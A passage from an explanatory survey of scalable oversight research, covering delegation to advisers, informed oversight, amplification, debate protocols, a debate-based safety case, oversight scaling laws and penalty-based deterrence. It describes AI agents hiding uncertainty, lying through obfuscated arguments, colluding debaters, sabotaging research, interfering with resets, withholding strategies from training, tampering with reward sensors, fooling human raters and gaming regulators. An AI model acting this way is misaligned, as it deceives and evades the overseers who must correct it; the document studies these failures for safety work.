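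The agent learns to predict the adviser's choices, and sometimes asks for help at random to improve its predictions. Before it acts on a prediction, it looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the adviser chose the predicted action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help again.

In the newest version, Plaut and colleagues choose the limit on distance according to T. A longer run then contains more mistakes in total, but fewer per step, and each is much less dangerous. Let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, each adding a risk of at most T^(−2/(2n+2)). With n = 1 and T = 10,000, the agent makes 10 mistakes that add a risk of at most 0.01 each, or 0.1 in total. With T = 100 million, it makes 100 mistakes that add at most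 0.0001 each, or 0.01 in total.

The 2024 paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe, whereas the newer one also guarantees high reward. Its proof splits regret into the loss from choosing worse actions than the adviser would have chosen in the same state and the loss from ending up in worse states. Total regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk. In the example with 100 million steps, the agent therefore loses at most about 1% of the maximum reward per step.

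The share of steps in which the agent must ask also shrinks, but slowly if situations are complicated. Leaving out constants, the bounds on that share are:

| Dimensions, n | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 32% | 18% | 7% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% | 39% |

With ten dimensions, the bound doesn't reach 10% until the agent has taken 10^22 steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds barely improve on asking at every step when there are many dimensions. They suggest giving the agent some examples to start with, so it wouldn't have to learn everything by asking.

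This guarantee is relative to the adviser, so if the adviser would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may have about the same chance. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, approaches the best possible performance even with a mediocre adviser, but only if that adviser never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that high-stakes applications should have an adviser who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

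The proofs also assume that the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments that cast doubt on this. The agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it must reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, because it had learned the wrong goal. They let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of the level, and compared ways of deciding when to do so.

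Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. The two best methods were asking whenever the agent's preferred action had a low probability and asking at random moments during the level. Plaut explains that random moments work well because running to the wall is harmless, so an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably gone wrong and can still ask. If the wall were a trap, an agent using that method would often ask too late.

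### The nuclear reactor and the diary

In an online discussion of Kosoy's research, a commenter asked why anyone should assume that the adviser avoids catastrophe and sometimes acts optimally. Such an adviser would need to understand a lot about the AI's decisions, including its model of the world.

Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. People who act sensibly on their own may not do so when they have to take over from an AI in the middle of a task without knowing its reasoning. She proposed that the adviser keep a "diary", writing down as much of their reasoning as possible. The diary counts as part of the environment. Since the agent does only what the adviser might do, it has to keep the diary too, which makes its reasoning visible to the adviser.

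The commenter replied that this solved only part of the problem, because the AI could also change the world in ways the adviser doesn't understand. For example, it might build a nuclear reactor when the adviser doesn't know how reactors work. The AI could explain the plan in the diary first, but to the commenter that seemed to be transparency under another name. Kosoy answered that the designers wouldn't have to add transparency separately, because an adviser wouldn't build a reactor without seeing an explanation of reactors, so the AI wouldn't either.

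This works if the adviser refuses to act on anything they don't understand, but it doesn't help if they only think they understand. Suppose one in 1,000 explanations the adviser could write contains a convincing but fatal error. An adviser who writes a single explanation will probably be fine, but an agent that searches thousands for the one that permits the most rewarding plan may well find one with such an error, for the same reason that comparing many plans turned a small error rate into a large risk in Holtman's case.

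Rohin Shah raised a similar case with Kosoy, in which the adviser doesn't realise that a complicated gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy replied that advisers wouldn't build weird, complicated things they didn't understand. She also thought the diary gave some protection against manipulation, since the AI could use only explanations that the adviser might have produced. But she didn't think this was enough, because the AI could list every argument for a plan and none against it. She hoped to strengthen this protection with ideas from debate, in which AI systems argue against each other.

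Shah also asked whether delegation was any safer than having a person review every action. Kosoy said the current version more or less gave the same safety with fewer reviews, provided the reviewer was very conservative.

Shah and Kosoy disagreed more about which disasters matter. Shah thought it extremely unlikely that an AI would cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried more about one that worked against people deliberately. Kosoy argued that most deliberate catastrophes also come from ignorance. An AI that hijacks its own reward channel, for example, may not know that its reward no longer reflects what people want. If it treats states where the channel is hijacked as possible traps, it will delegate to the adviser before entering one, and a sane adviser won't enter it.

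This reply depends on the agent having a hypothesis in which the hijacked channel is a trap. Shah suspected that finding the right hypotheses was the main difficulty, while Kosoy thought it was no harder than finding the hypotheses any highly capable AI would need. The reply also assumes the agent follows the delegation rule. Plaut concedes a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends his approach for training, where designers can make an agent uncertain about its objective, giving it a reason to ask.

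### Asking less of the adviser

Kosoy has also looked for weaker assumptions. One is that the adviser avoids whatever they believe, rightly or wrongly, to be a trap. The agent would then do as well as possible according to the adviser's beliefs. Kosoy admits that this is worse than a guarantee about the real world, but building such an agent would still be the best available strategy from the adviser's point of view. Her 2019 theorem doesn't cover this case, which would need a model where the adviser can't observe everything.

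The difference matters when the adviser is wrong. Suppose a reactor is worth 10 if it works and −100 if it melts down. An adviser who puts the risk of a meltdown at 1% expects a gain of 8.9, so an agent that chooses the best action according to the adviser's beliefs builds the reactor. If the true risk is 30%, the expected loss is 23.

In another revision, Kosoy allowed the adviser a small probability of losing long-term value, because even a careful adviser acting alone wouldn't be completely safe. She wants a safe AI to be able to stop a dangerous one, which people can't do on their own.

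She later proposed the "Hippocratic principle", which requires that an AI not make things worse, in the user's estimation, than if the user had carried on alone. In one scheme that follows it, the user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail without the AI's help, and when. The AI considers short series of actions that the user might have taken, and picks one at random from the fraction φ that would lead to the most optimistic reports. It then checks the user's new forecast and repeats the process.

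The AI might raise the forecast by misleading the user. If the user acting alone would be misled with probability δ in that period, the probability under the AI is at most δ/φ. If δ is 0.1% and φ is 10%, the bound is 1%. Kosoy counts being misled as a failure, and she keeps the periods short because users with a hard task may expect to fail eventually but rarely soon.

Kosoy considers these assumptions weaker than the 2019 ones because the user no longer has to avoid every trap. But another commenter noted that the user's forecasts still have to be accurate. If the user estimates the risk of failing soon at 0.1% when it is really 5%, the AI may still choose a φ of 10%, and the bound on the probability of misleading the user rises from 1% to 50%.

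## Can an overseer judge work it could not do itself?

In the models of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues, advisers help the agent by doing its task, at least passably. A judge only has to score the agent's work. People can often do this for tasks they couldn't perform themselves. For example, a beginner can tell which of two Go professionals won by looking at the final score. But the judge's score becomes the agent's reward, so the agent learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly, including work that only looks good.

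### Knowing what the agent knows

Christiano assumes in his training methods that the overseer knows at least everything the agent knows. He calls the problem of meeting this condition "informed oversight". An overseer much smarter than the agent can still lack some of the agent's knowledge.

In one of his examples, an agent must produce original art. Suppose there are a million obscure paintings, of which the judge knows 900,000 and the agent only 1,000. The agent probably knows roughly 100 that the judge doesn't. Copies of the other 900 get low scores in training, so the agent learns to copy from those 100.

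Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, states the condition formally. The agent produces an action y, worth U(y) to the overseer, and receives a reward B(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, then from the agent's point of view, maximising the reward is the same as maximising U. Roughly, "efficient" means that the agent can't predict whether the estimate will be too high or too low. Suppose an original painting is worth 6 and a copy 0. If a judge's scores are randomly 3 too high or 3 too low, originals still average 6 and copies 0, so the agent paints originals. But a judge who mistakes copies for originals and admires their technique may give them 8, in which case the agent paints copies.

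The overseer could give a low score to anything it doesn't understand, but this would waste much of what the agent knows. An agent defending a computer network might learn from millions of attacks that blocking a certain pattern of traffic prevents break-ins, although nobody can say why. An overseer who rejects the action loses the benefit, while a less careful competitor gets it. The overseer could also ask for an explanation, but it would then have to tell true explanations from merely convincing ones. The approach in Kosoy's diary has the same difficulty.

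Seeing how the agent reached its decision would help the judge. If the art agent looks up paintings in an external memory, the judge can check which ones it consulted. If the agent memorised them during training, the judge needs some way to read them out of the network's weights.

### An overseer made of a person and copies of the agent

One way to help the overseer keep up with the agent is to let it use the agent. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call this iterated amplification. A human expert, H, works with several copies of the agent, X:

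1. H receives a question, splits it into smaller questions, and gives each one to a copy of X.
2. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
3. X learns to predict the answers that the whole team gives.
4. The improved X replaces the old copies, and the process repeats.

At first X answers at random, so it learns to answer only the questions H can answer alone. H can then use X's answers to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn. For example, to compare two designs for a public transport system, H might ask copies of X about their usefulness, costs and risks. The copies could split the question of usefulness further, into routes, capacity and waiting times. To save human time, a second model learns to split questions and combine answers as H would.

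The method's key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies don't have to work together efficiently. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them.

They tested the method on five toy problems. In one, X sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. H splits this into two questions, asking where the item is halfway through and then where it goes from there. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question. However, it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while the other system needed tens of millions of correct answers.

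This is good evidence that the training process can work without anybody supplying the answers. But H was a short program written for each task, so the experiments don't show that people can split up real problems. Errors can also accumulate. If X is right about the result of two shuffles 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the result of 32 shuffles depends on 16 such answers and is right only about 85% of the time.

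*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the team also inspects the model as it changes during training. This makes the team an overseer as well as a teacher, which brings back the problem of informed oversight. The model may pick up patterns from its training data that the team never finds through step-by-step reasoning. Amplification makes the problem smaller, since the team only has to understand a model slightly more capable than the copies it already has. But early in training, when the copies can't help much, the human needs to understand the model almost unaided.

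### Two debaters and a limited judge

Another approach is to have a second agent look for flaws in the first one's work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue in front of a human judge. Each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. In the paper's example, the agents are asked where the judge should go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can weigh these points without having thought of either. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

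The formal result replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. What H can decide depends on who helps it:

| Who speaks | The answer to question q is "yes" if | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) = 1 | P |
| Alice, once | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
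| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| Both, for polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

The judge can handle problems in NP with one agent, because every "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. It can handle all of PSPACE with two debaters who play perfectly. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most experts believe it is much larger. One problem in PSPACE is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves, where a winning move has to work against every reply.

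Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, but suppose Alice says 173. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, where the true numbers are 97 and 75. If her two numbers add up to 173, at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue. After ten splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range up to 2^n, the debate takes only n splits, whereas testing every number would take about 2^n checks.

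"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could identify 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. Two agents who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest agent had to name its digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest agent won 74.4% of the time with the same judge.

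*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) showed that for any problem that an efficient debate can decide, the number of places in the debate that the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20.

### What the theorem assumes about the judge

The theorem assumes that the judge, H, always gives the right verdict on the last step. Suppose the judge thinks 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. Alice can then claim 173 primes and give the correct count for every range that doesn't contain 91. Bob can only follow the false counts down to 91, where the judge sides with Alice. Alice wins every time with this false claim, even though the judge is right about 1,023 of the 1,024 numbers. Random mistakes do less damage, because the judge can repeat the check.

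A human judge has to meet several other conditions, most of which Irving and colleagues discuss as reasons to worry:

- The judge can follow an argument made of ideas they don't understand. In a debate of 100 statements, a person may be able to keep only three in mind at a time. That is enough in theory, but it may make people more error-prone.
- The judge goes by the argument even when it contradicts what they already believe. People tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they like. Irving and colleagues suggest voting among several judges, training them, and finding out which kinds of question they judge badly.
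- The judge applies the rules strictly. One exposed flaw should lose the debate, even if the same debater also made a moving speech.
- No debater can manipulate the judge into a dangerous act. Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to do this, so they recommend short statements that give the opponent time to object.
- The judge can check the evidence. Nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

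The debaters must also be about equally strong and must compete. If both were rewarded for seeming honest, they could agree on a lie. Irving and colleagues accept that whether people are good enough judges is a question for experiments. They consider an honest admission of ignorance a harmless way for a debate to end, but warn that successful lies could be disastrous.

### Flaws that nobody can find

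The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a liar can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use prime numbers to explain the problem.

Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test which shows that x isn't prime, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false. But he would have to factor x to find out which one, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. The rules require him to show where her argument fails, so his test doesn't help him. He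 has a one in ten chance of guessing the right range, and after three rounds the chance that he has guessed right every time is one in a thousand. Arguments like Alice's, called obfuscated arguments, also turned up in experiments with human debaters.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making one debater, Alice, write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. A judge could therefore check a long contract drafted by an AI system by reading only a few of its sentences.

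Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for human judges who don't always agree. In their example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study, claiming that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. The number of judgements needed depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final conclusion is to small changes in the raters' probabilities.

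A constant number of samples can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol counts Alice as wrong if she is off by more than about 0.17 percentage points, and it draws about 20 million samples to check. The proof is meant to show that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and the protocol wasn't designed to keep it small, but nobody could hire enough raters to run the protocol as written.

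It also works only when a person with enough time could check the whole argument. An AI system may reach a correct conclusion by a kind of intuition that it can't spell out as such an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong about some questions, as with the judge who thinks 91 is prime. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with similar aims that use a single agent, so nobody has to keep two debaters from colluding.

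### Making the liar locate the error

Prover-estimator debate also lets the debaters skip most of the argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true, so he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. A human judges in the last round. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the bigger the error, the more she gains.

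In the example with ten ranges, Bob gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

An argument whose flaw nobody can find therefore earns Alice nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using a limited multiple of Alice's computing power, can always find probabilities that she can't reliably improve on.

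However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many of their parts a little. An honest Alice needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of all studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is then 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could defeat the conclusion.

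The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false. This makes it less useful but not less safe. The guarantee also weakens quickly as debates get deeper. An honest Alice can count on an average reward of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of times the argument is split. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1/4,096. Bob has to keep Alice's dishonest gains below that level, and the bound on his computing cost grows with the inverse square of the level he aims for. This alone multiplies the cost by more than 16 million. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so it favours shallow arguments with few, well-supported parts.

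An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition. So even a mathematical guarantee carries some of the risk that Ord and colleagues described, that the argument itself is unsound.

### A safety case that lists its assumptions

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what else a developer would have to show before relying on such a theorem. They imagine an AI company using an agent for its own research, where the main danger is that the agent sabotages the research with false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The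 safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has made the agent so good at debate that neither debater could gain much by changing strategy.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if the agent deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, an agent might never try a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to hear. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably, and they call it a major gap.

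The second claim requires judges without large systematic errors and a debate protocol, such as prover-estimator debate, that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure. They add that the theorems don't cover a debater who uses the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument, which judges who see only one part wouldn't notice. To save human time, their plan also has a model predict the human verdicts, but the model might misrepresent those verdicts, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

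The fourth claim depends on a low-stakes condition that Christiano proposed in 2021, under which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let D be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, and leaving out constants, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most

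D × k × √T

If D is 1, k is 100 and T is a million, the bound is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. If one decision can cause a loss of 10,000, the bound rises to 1,000 per decision and is of little use. Frequent retraining can limit many small errors, but it can't undo a single catastrophic error.

Buhl and colleagues then ask how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage the research. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions in each run, its error rate is 1%, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. It makes 10 errors per run on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. But the agent would also average 1% if it behaved perfectly in two runs out of three and took 30 bad actions in the third. The developers therefore need evidence that errors don't cluster. Retraining within each run and resetting between runs both help, though Buhl and colleagues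 acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and that the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems. They hope the condition could hold for an early system that helps with alignment research under careful conditions. The sketch is still useful because it shows researchers which gaps to work on.

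*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of work more broadly because alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after building it, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. Honesty may also be too narrow a goal. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), debaters can answer honestly, follow the rules, and still reveal information they shouldn't.

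### What happens as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between overseer and agent. They treated oversight as a game between the two and gave each model two Elo ratings, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight. Elo ratings are used to rank chess players, and a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points. They then fitted curves for how the models' ratings rise with general ability. The curves are flat where a model is too weak to play the game at all and where it has nothing left to learn.

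They also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

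The rates fall further when the overseen systems are stronger. Debate did much better than the other games, but it still failed almost half the time, which makes it far less reliable than the overseer most proofs assume.

These results bear on the idea from Ofer's discussion that each AI helper could vouch for a slightly stronger one, as in a proof by induction. Unlike an induction, a chain of overseers can fail at any link. Suppose the ordinary Elo formula applies and the overseer's role adds 400 points to its rating. Overseeing an AI rated 400 points higher in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Smaller steps therefore raise the overall success rate at first, but adding more eventually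 lowers it. Without the bonus, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%, so adding links lowers the success rate from the start.

### Correcting for what the judge believes

Developers could also accept that the judge will make mistakes and try to allow for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with an experiment in which an agent had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People scored the agent from video and sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the agent for blocking their view. If the developers had known what those people believed, they could have credited the score to grasping the ball rather than to the hand's actual position.

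In the formal model, a person cares about certain features of the agent's behaviour. The true value of that behaviour is the sum, over all features, of how strongly each is present times how much the person likes it. The person's score uses the same formula, but with the features they believe to be present.

Suppose a judge cares about whether a program works and whether it is secure. They give 3 to a program they believe works but is insecure, and 8 to one they believe works and is secure. Working must then be worth 3 and security 5. If the second program is actually insecure, its true value is 3, so the agent should receive that instead of 8. The agent can thus learn to value security even from a judge who didn't notice that the program was insecure.

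But if the judge believes that every program they see is both working and secure, every score is 8. The developers can infer only that the two features are worth 8 together, so security might be worth nothing. Lang and Forré call this ambiguity, and they prove that it disappears if the judge's beliefs vary enough for every possible combination of features to be a weighted sum of combinations the judge has believed a program had.

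This approach assumes that the developers know how the judge is wrong, instead of assuming that the judge is right. In the example, they must know that the judge thought the second program was secure. If they wrongly assume that the judge noticed the fault, both programs count as working but insecure, and the scores of 3 and 8 contradict each other. Lang and Forré agree that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a looser model is enough if it can represent every set of values and scores that the exact one could, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one by adapting large AI models, but their results are theoretical. A model that predicts exactly when a judge will be fooled would also be useful to an agent trying to fool the judge.

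## When is the threat of a penalty enough?

An enforcer can deter offences while missing most of them, if the penalty for those it catches is large enough, whereas a judge has to score the agent's work correctly almost every time. Punishment therefore seems to demand little of the overseer.

### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from any other use of their time. Suppose an offence brings a gain g, the authorities convict the offender with probability p, and the penalty is f. For someone who cares only about the average result, the offence doesn't pay if

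p × f > g

With a gain of $10 million and a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must be above $200 million. This version lets the offender keep the gain after a conviction. FindLaw describes another in which the offender loses it, so the condition becomes p × f > (1 − p) × g and the threshold falls to $190 million. (In the shortcut example, losing the gain was the whole penalty.)

If an offender neither likes nor dislikes risk, doubling the chance of detection deters them exactly as much as doubling the penalty. People with experience of the courts often say that the chance of detection matters more, and Becker showed that this would be true of offenders who like taking risks. An agent that maximises its expected reward is neutral about risk, so in theory even a tiny chance of detection can deter it if the penalty is large enough.

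But penalties are usually limited. Suppose a company can pay at most $50 million before it goes bankrupt. At a 5% chance of detection, it expects to lose at most $2.5 million, so the threat won't deter an offence that brings in more than that. Deterring the $10 million offence would require a chance of detection above 20%. If the gain were $60 million, even certain detection wouldn't be enough unless the court also took back the gain. Many statutes, including recent ones on AI, also cap fines.

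But gains may have no upper limit. For any fixed chance of detection p and penalty f, an offence that gains more than p × f is still profitable. Taking back the gain helps less as the gain grows. If an offender who is caught loses the gain and also pays a maximum penalty of $50 million, the chance of detection must be above 55% to deter an offence that gains $60 million, and above 95% for one that gains $1 billion.

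Becker pointed out that society could reduce crime almost at will by raising both the probability of conviction (p) and the severity of punishment (f), but that policing and most punishments are expensive. He measured a prison sentence's cost to the offender by the earnings and freedom lost. Those losses don't deter an AI agent unless its reward function includes them.

### Alarms around the reward

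Holtman avoids both ceiling problems by writing the penalty into the reward function. His paperclip agent's reward depends on a sensor that counts new paperclips and sends the number to the agent's computer. The agent can raise that number by making paperclips, altering the sensor, or changing the number stored in the computer. As with the input terminal, a number like 10^10000 would make tampering worth almost any risk.

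He therefore caps the reward at M per step, where M is a generous estimate of how many paperclips the agent could honestly make, say 5,000. Over its whole future, the agent can then expect at most

B = M + γM + γ²M + … = M / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, B is 50,000. Holtman also surrounds the sensor and the computer with "safety zones", which are areas fitted with burglar alarms. The full reward for each step is

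min(M, paperclips counted) − β × B × breach

where breach is 1 if an alarm has detected something in a zone and 0 otherwise.

The agent can gain at most B by tampering, and it loses at least βB if the breach is detected. The penalty therefore deters tampering when p × βB > B, where p is the probability of detection. This simplifies to β > 1/p. If the agent has a 99% chance of going unnoticed, p is 1% and β must be above 100. Holtman's example uses 200, so the agent expects to lose at least 2B for a gain of at most B.

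The margin is wider when honest work produces more. An agent that makes 4,000 paperclips per step expects 40,000 in total, so tampering can add only 10,000. The penalty for a breach is 200 × 50,000, or 10 million, so any chance of detection above 0.1% deters the agent.

The designer can do this because he sets both the largest possible gain and the penalty, which no legislature can do. But the alarms must have some chance of working, and the agent must know it. If the agent finds a way to fool them every time, p is zero and no multiplier is large enough to deter the agent.

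A very large β also creates a new danger, because the agent is penalized for any breach, including one it didn't cause. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a passer-by wanders into a zone. This lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.2B if β is 200, and by 20B, or 20 times the most the agent could ever receive, if β is 20,000. The agent then has a strong reason to build defences around the zones, and Holtman warns that these defences could be dangerous to bystanders.

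His alternative is to bait the agent with a button in a third zone. Pressing it earns a reward larger than B. The penalty for entering that zone is larger than this reward but smaller than the penalties for the other two. If an agent with limited resources finds a way past the alarms that takes few resources, it will go for the button first, and pressing the button triggers an interlock that stops the agent. As with Holtman's other interlocks, the agent has no reason to disable this one beforehand.

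### A regulator whose fines become prices

A burglar alarm can detect an object in the wrong place but not most harmful conduct, so enforcement often depends on victims coming forward. In *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, Holtman (2021) imagines a company that uses a reinforcement learner to deal with customers and maximise profit. Customers who feel mistreated may complain to the market regulator, which may fine the company. As its world model improves, the agent learns which customers are likely to complain. It gives them the expensive services they are entitled to, mistreats the others, and treats the occasional fine as a cost of doing business.

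Suppose a service costs the company 30 to provide, and withholding it leads to a fine of 1,000 if the customer complains. The company has equal numbers of three kinds of customer, who complain with probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.01%. An agent that can't tell them apart expects an average fine of about 37 for each customer it refuses, so it serves everyone. An agent that can tell them apart expects fines of 100, 10 and 0.1, so it serves only the customers most likely to complain. The same fine from the same regulator may therefore deter one agent but fail to deter another that is better at predicting who will complain.

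Holtman leaves the question of whether this behaviour is always wrong or acceptable within limits to public debate. He worries more about a market in which every company and customer has such an agent, because competition would force companies to game everyone around them ever more desperately. In 2021, he thought this would take at least one more major technical breakthrough.

He proposes several remedies. The table shows the penalty that the agent in the example expects for withholding the service under each one. The agent provides the service if that penalty is above 30.

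| | 10% complain | 1% complain | 0.01% complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fines | 100, served | 10, not served | 0.1, not served |
| Regulator removed from the agent's world model | 0, not served | 0, not served | 0, not served |
| Fines multiplied by 100 in the reward | 10,000, served | 1,000, served | 10, not served |
| Penalty of 40 for each customer mistreated | 40, served | 40, served | 40, served |

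As Holtman says, an agent whose model contains no regulator can't treat a fine as a price. It also has no reason to favour customers who complain, but in this example it treats customers equally by mistreating all of them, unless something else in its design prevents that. Removing the stop button from the planning world worked better because a button stops the agent whether or not the agent expects it to, while a fine influences the agent only if the agent expects it.

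The company would still pay real fines, and its managers could respond by redesigning the agent, so this remedy makes some sense if the regulator's real target is the managers. But it is hard to carry out, because deep learning spreads what an agent has learned across a huge set of opaque numbers, and Holtman described reliably editing such models as an open problem. Leaving fines out of the profit calculation is easier and has much the same effect, although the agent may still detect other consequences of the regulator's existence.

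Multiplying fines by 100 lowers the complaint rate below which mistreatment is profitable from 3% to 0.03%, but customers below the new rate remain unprotected. Holtman acknowledges that this remedy arguably works only if all mistreated customers are equally likely to complain. He considers it safer to penalise mistreatment directly. That also protects customers who rarely complain, but someone has to define mistreatment and find a way to measure it when nobody complains.

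Another of his designs doesn't rely on penalties. Modeled on corporate legal compliance officers, it uses software to delete illegal actions from the agent's list of options before the agent compares their profits. If the software deletes the option of showing gambling advertisements to minors, for example, the agent can't choose it, so the chance of detection no longer matters. Holtman suggests that programmers translate the relevant laws into rules by hand. He says that how much this would reduce gaming depends on how good the laws are.

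### Who fills the gaps in the rules?

A penalty or a hand-written rule covers only what somebody thought of. Economists have long studied the same problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation, but nobody can foresee every situation or verify everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and that designers should expect them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models.

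In the paper's main example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot's reward depends only on boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk round it, because she knows that she might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. Courts and social norms have in effect added a term about vases to her contract, and both she and her employer could count on this when they signed it. By default, nothing adds such a term to the robot's reward.

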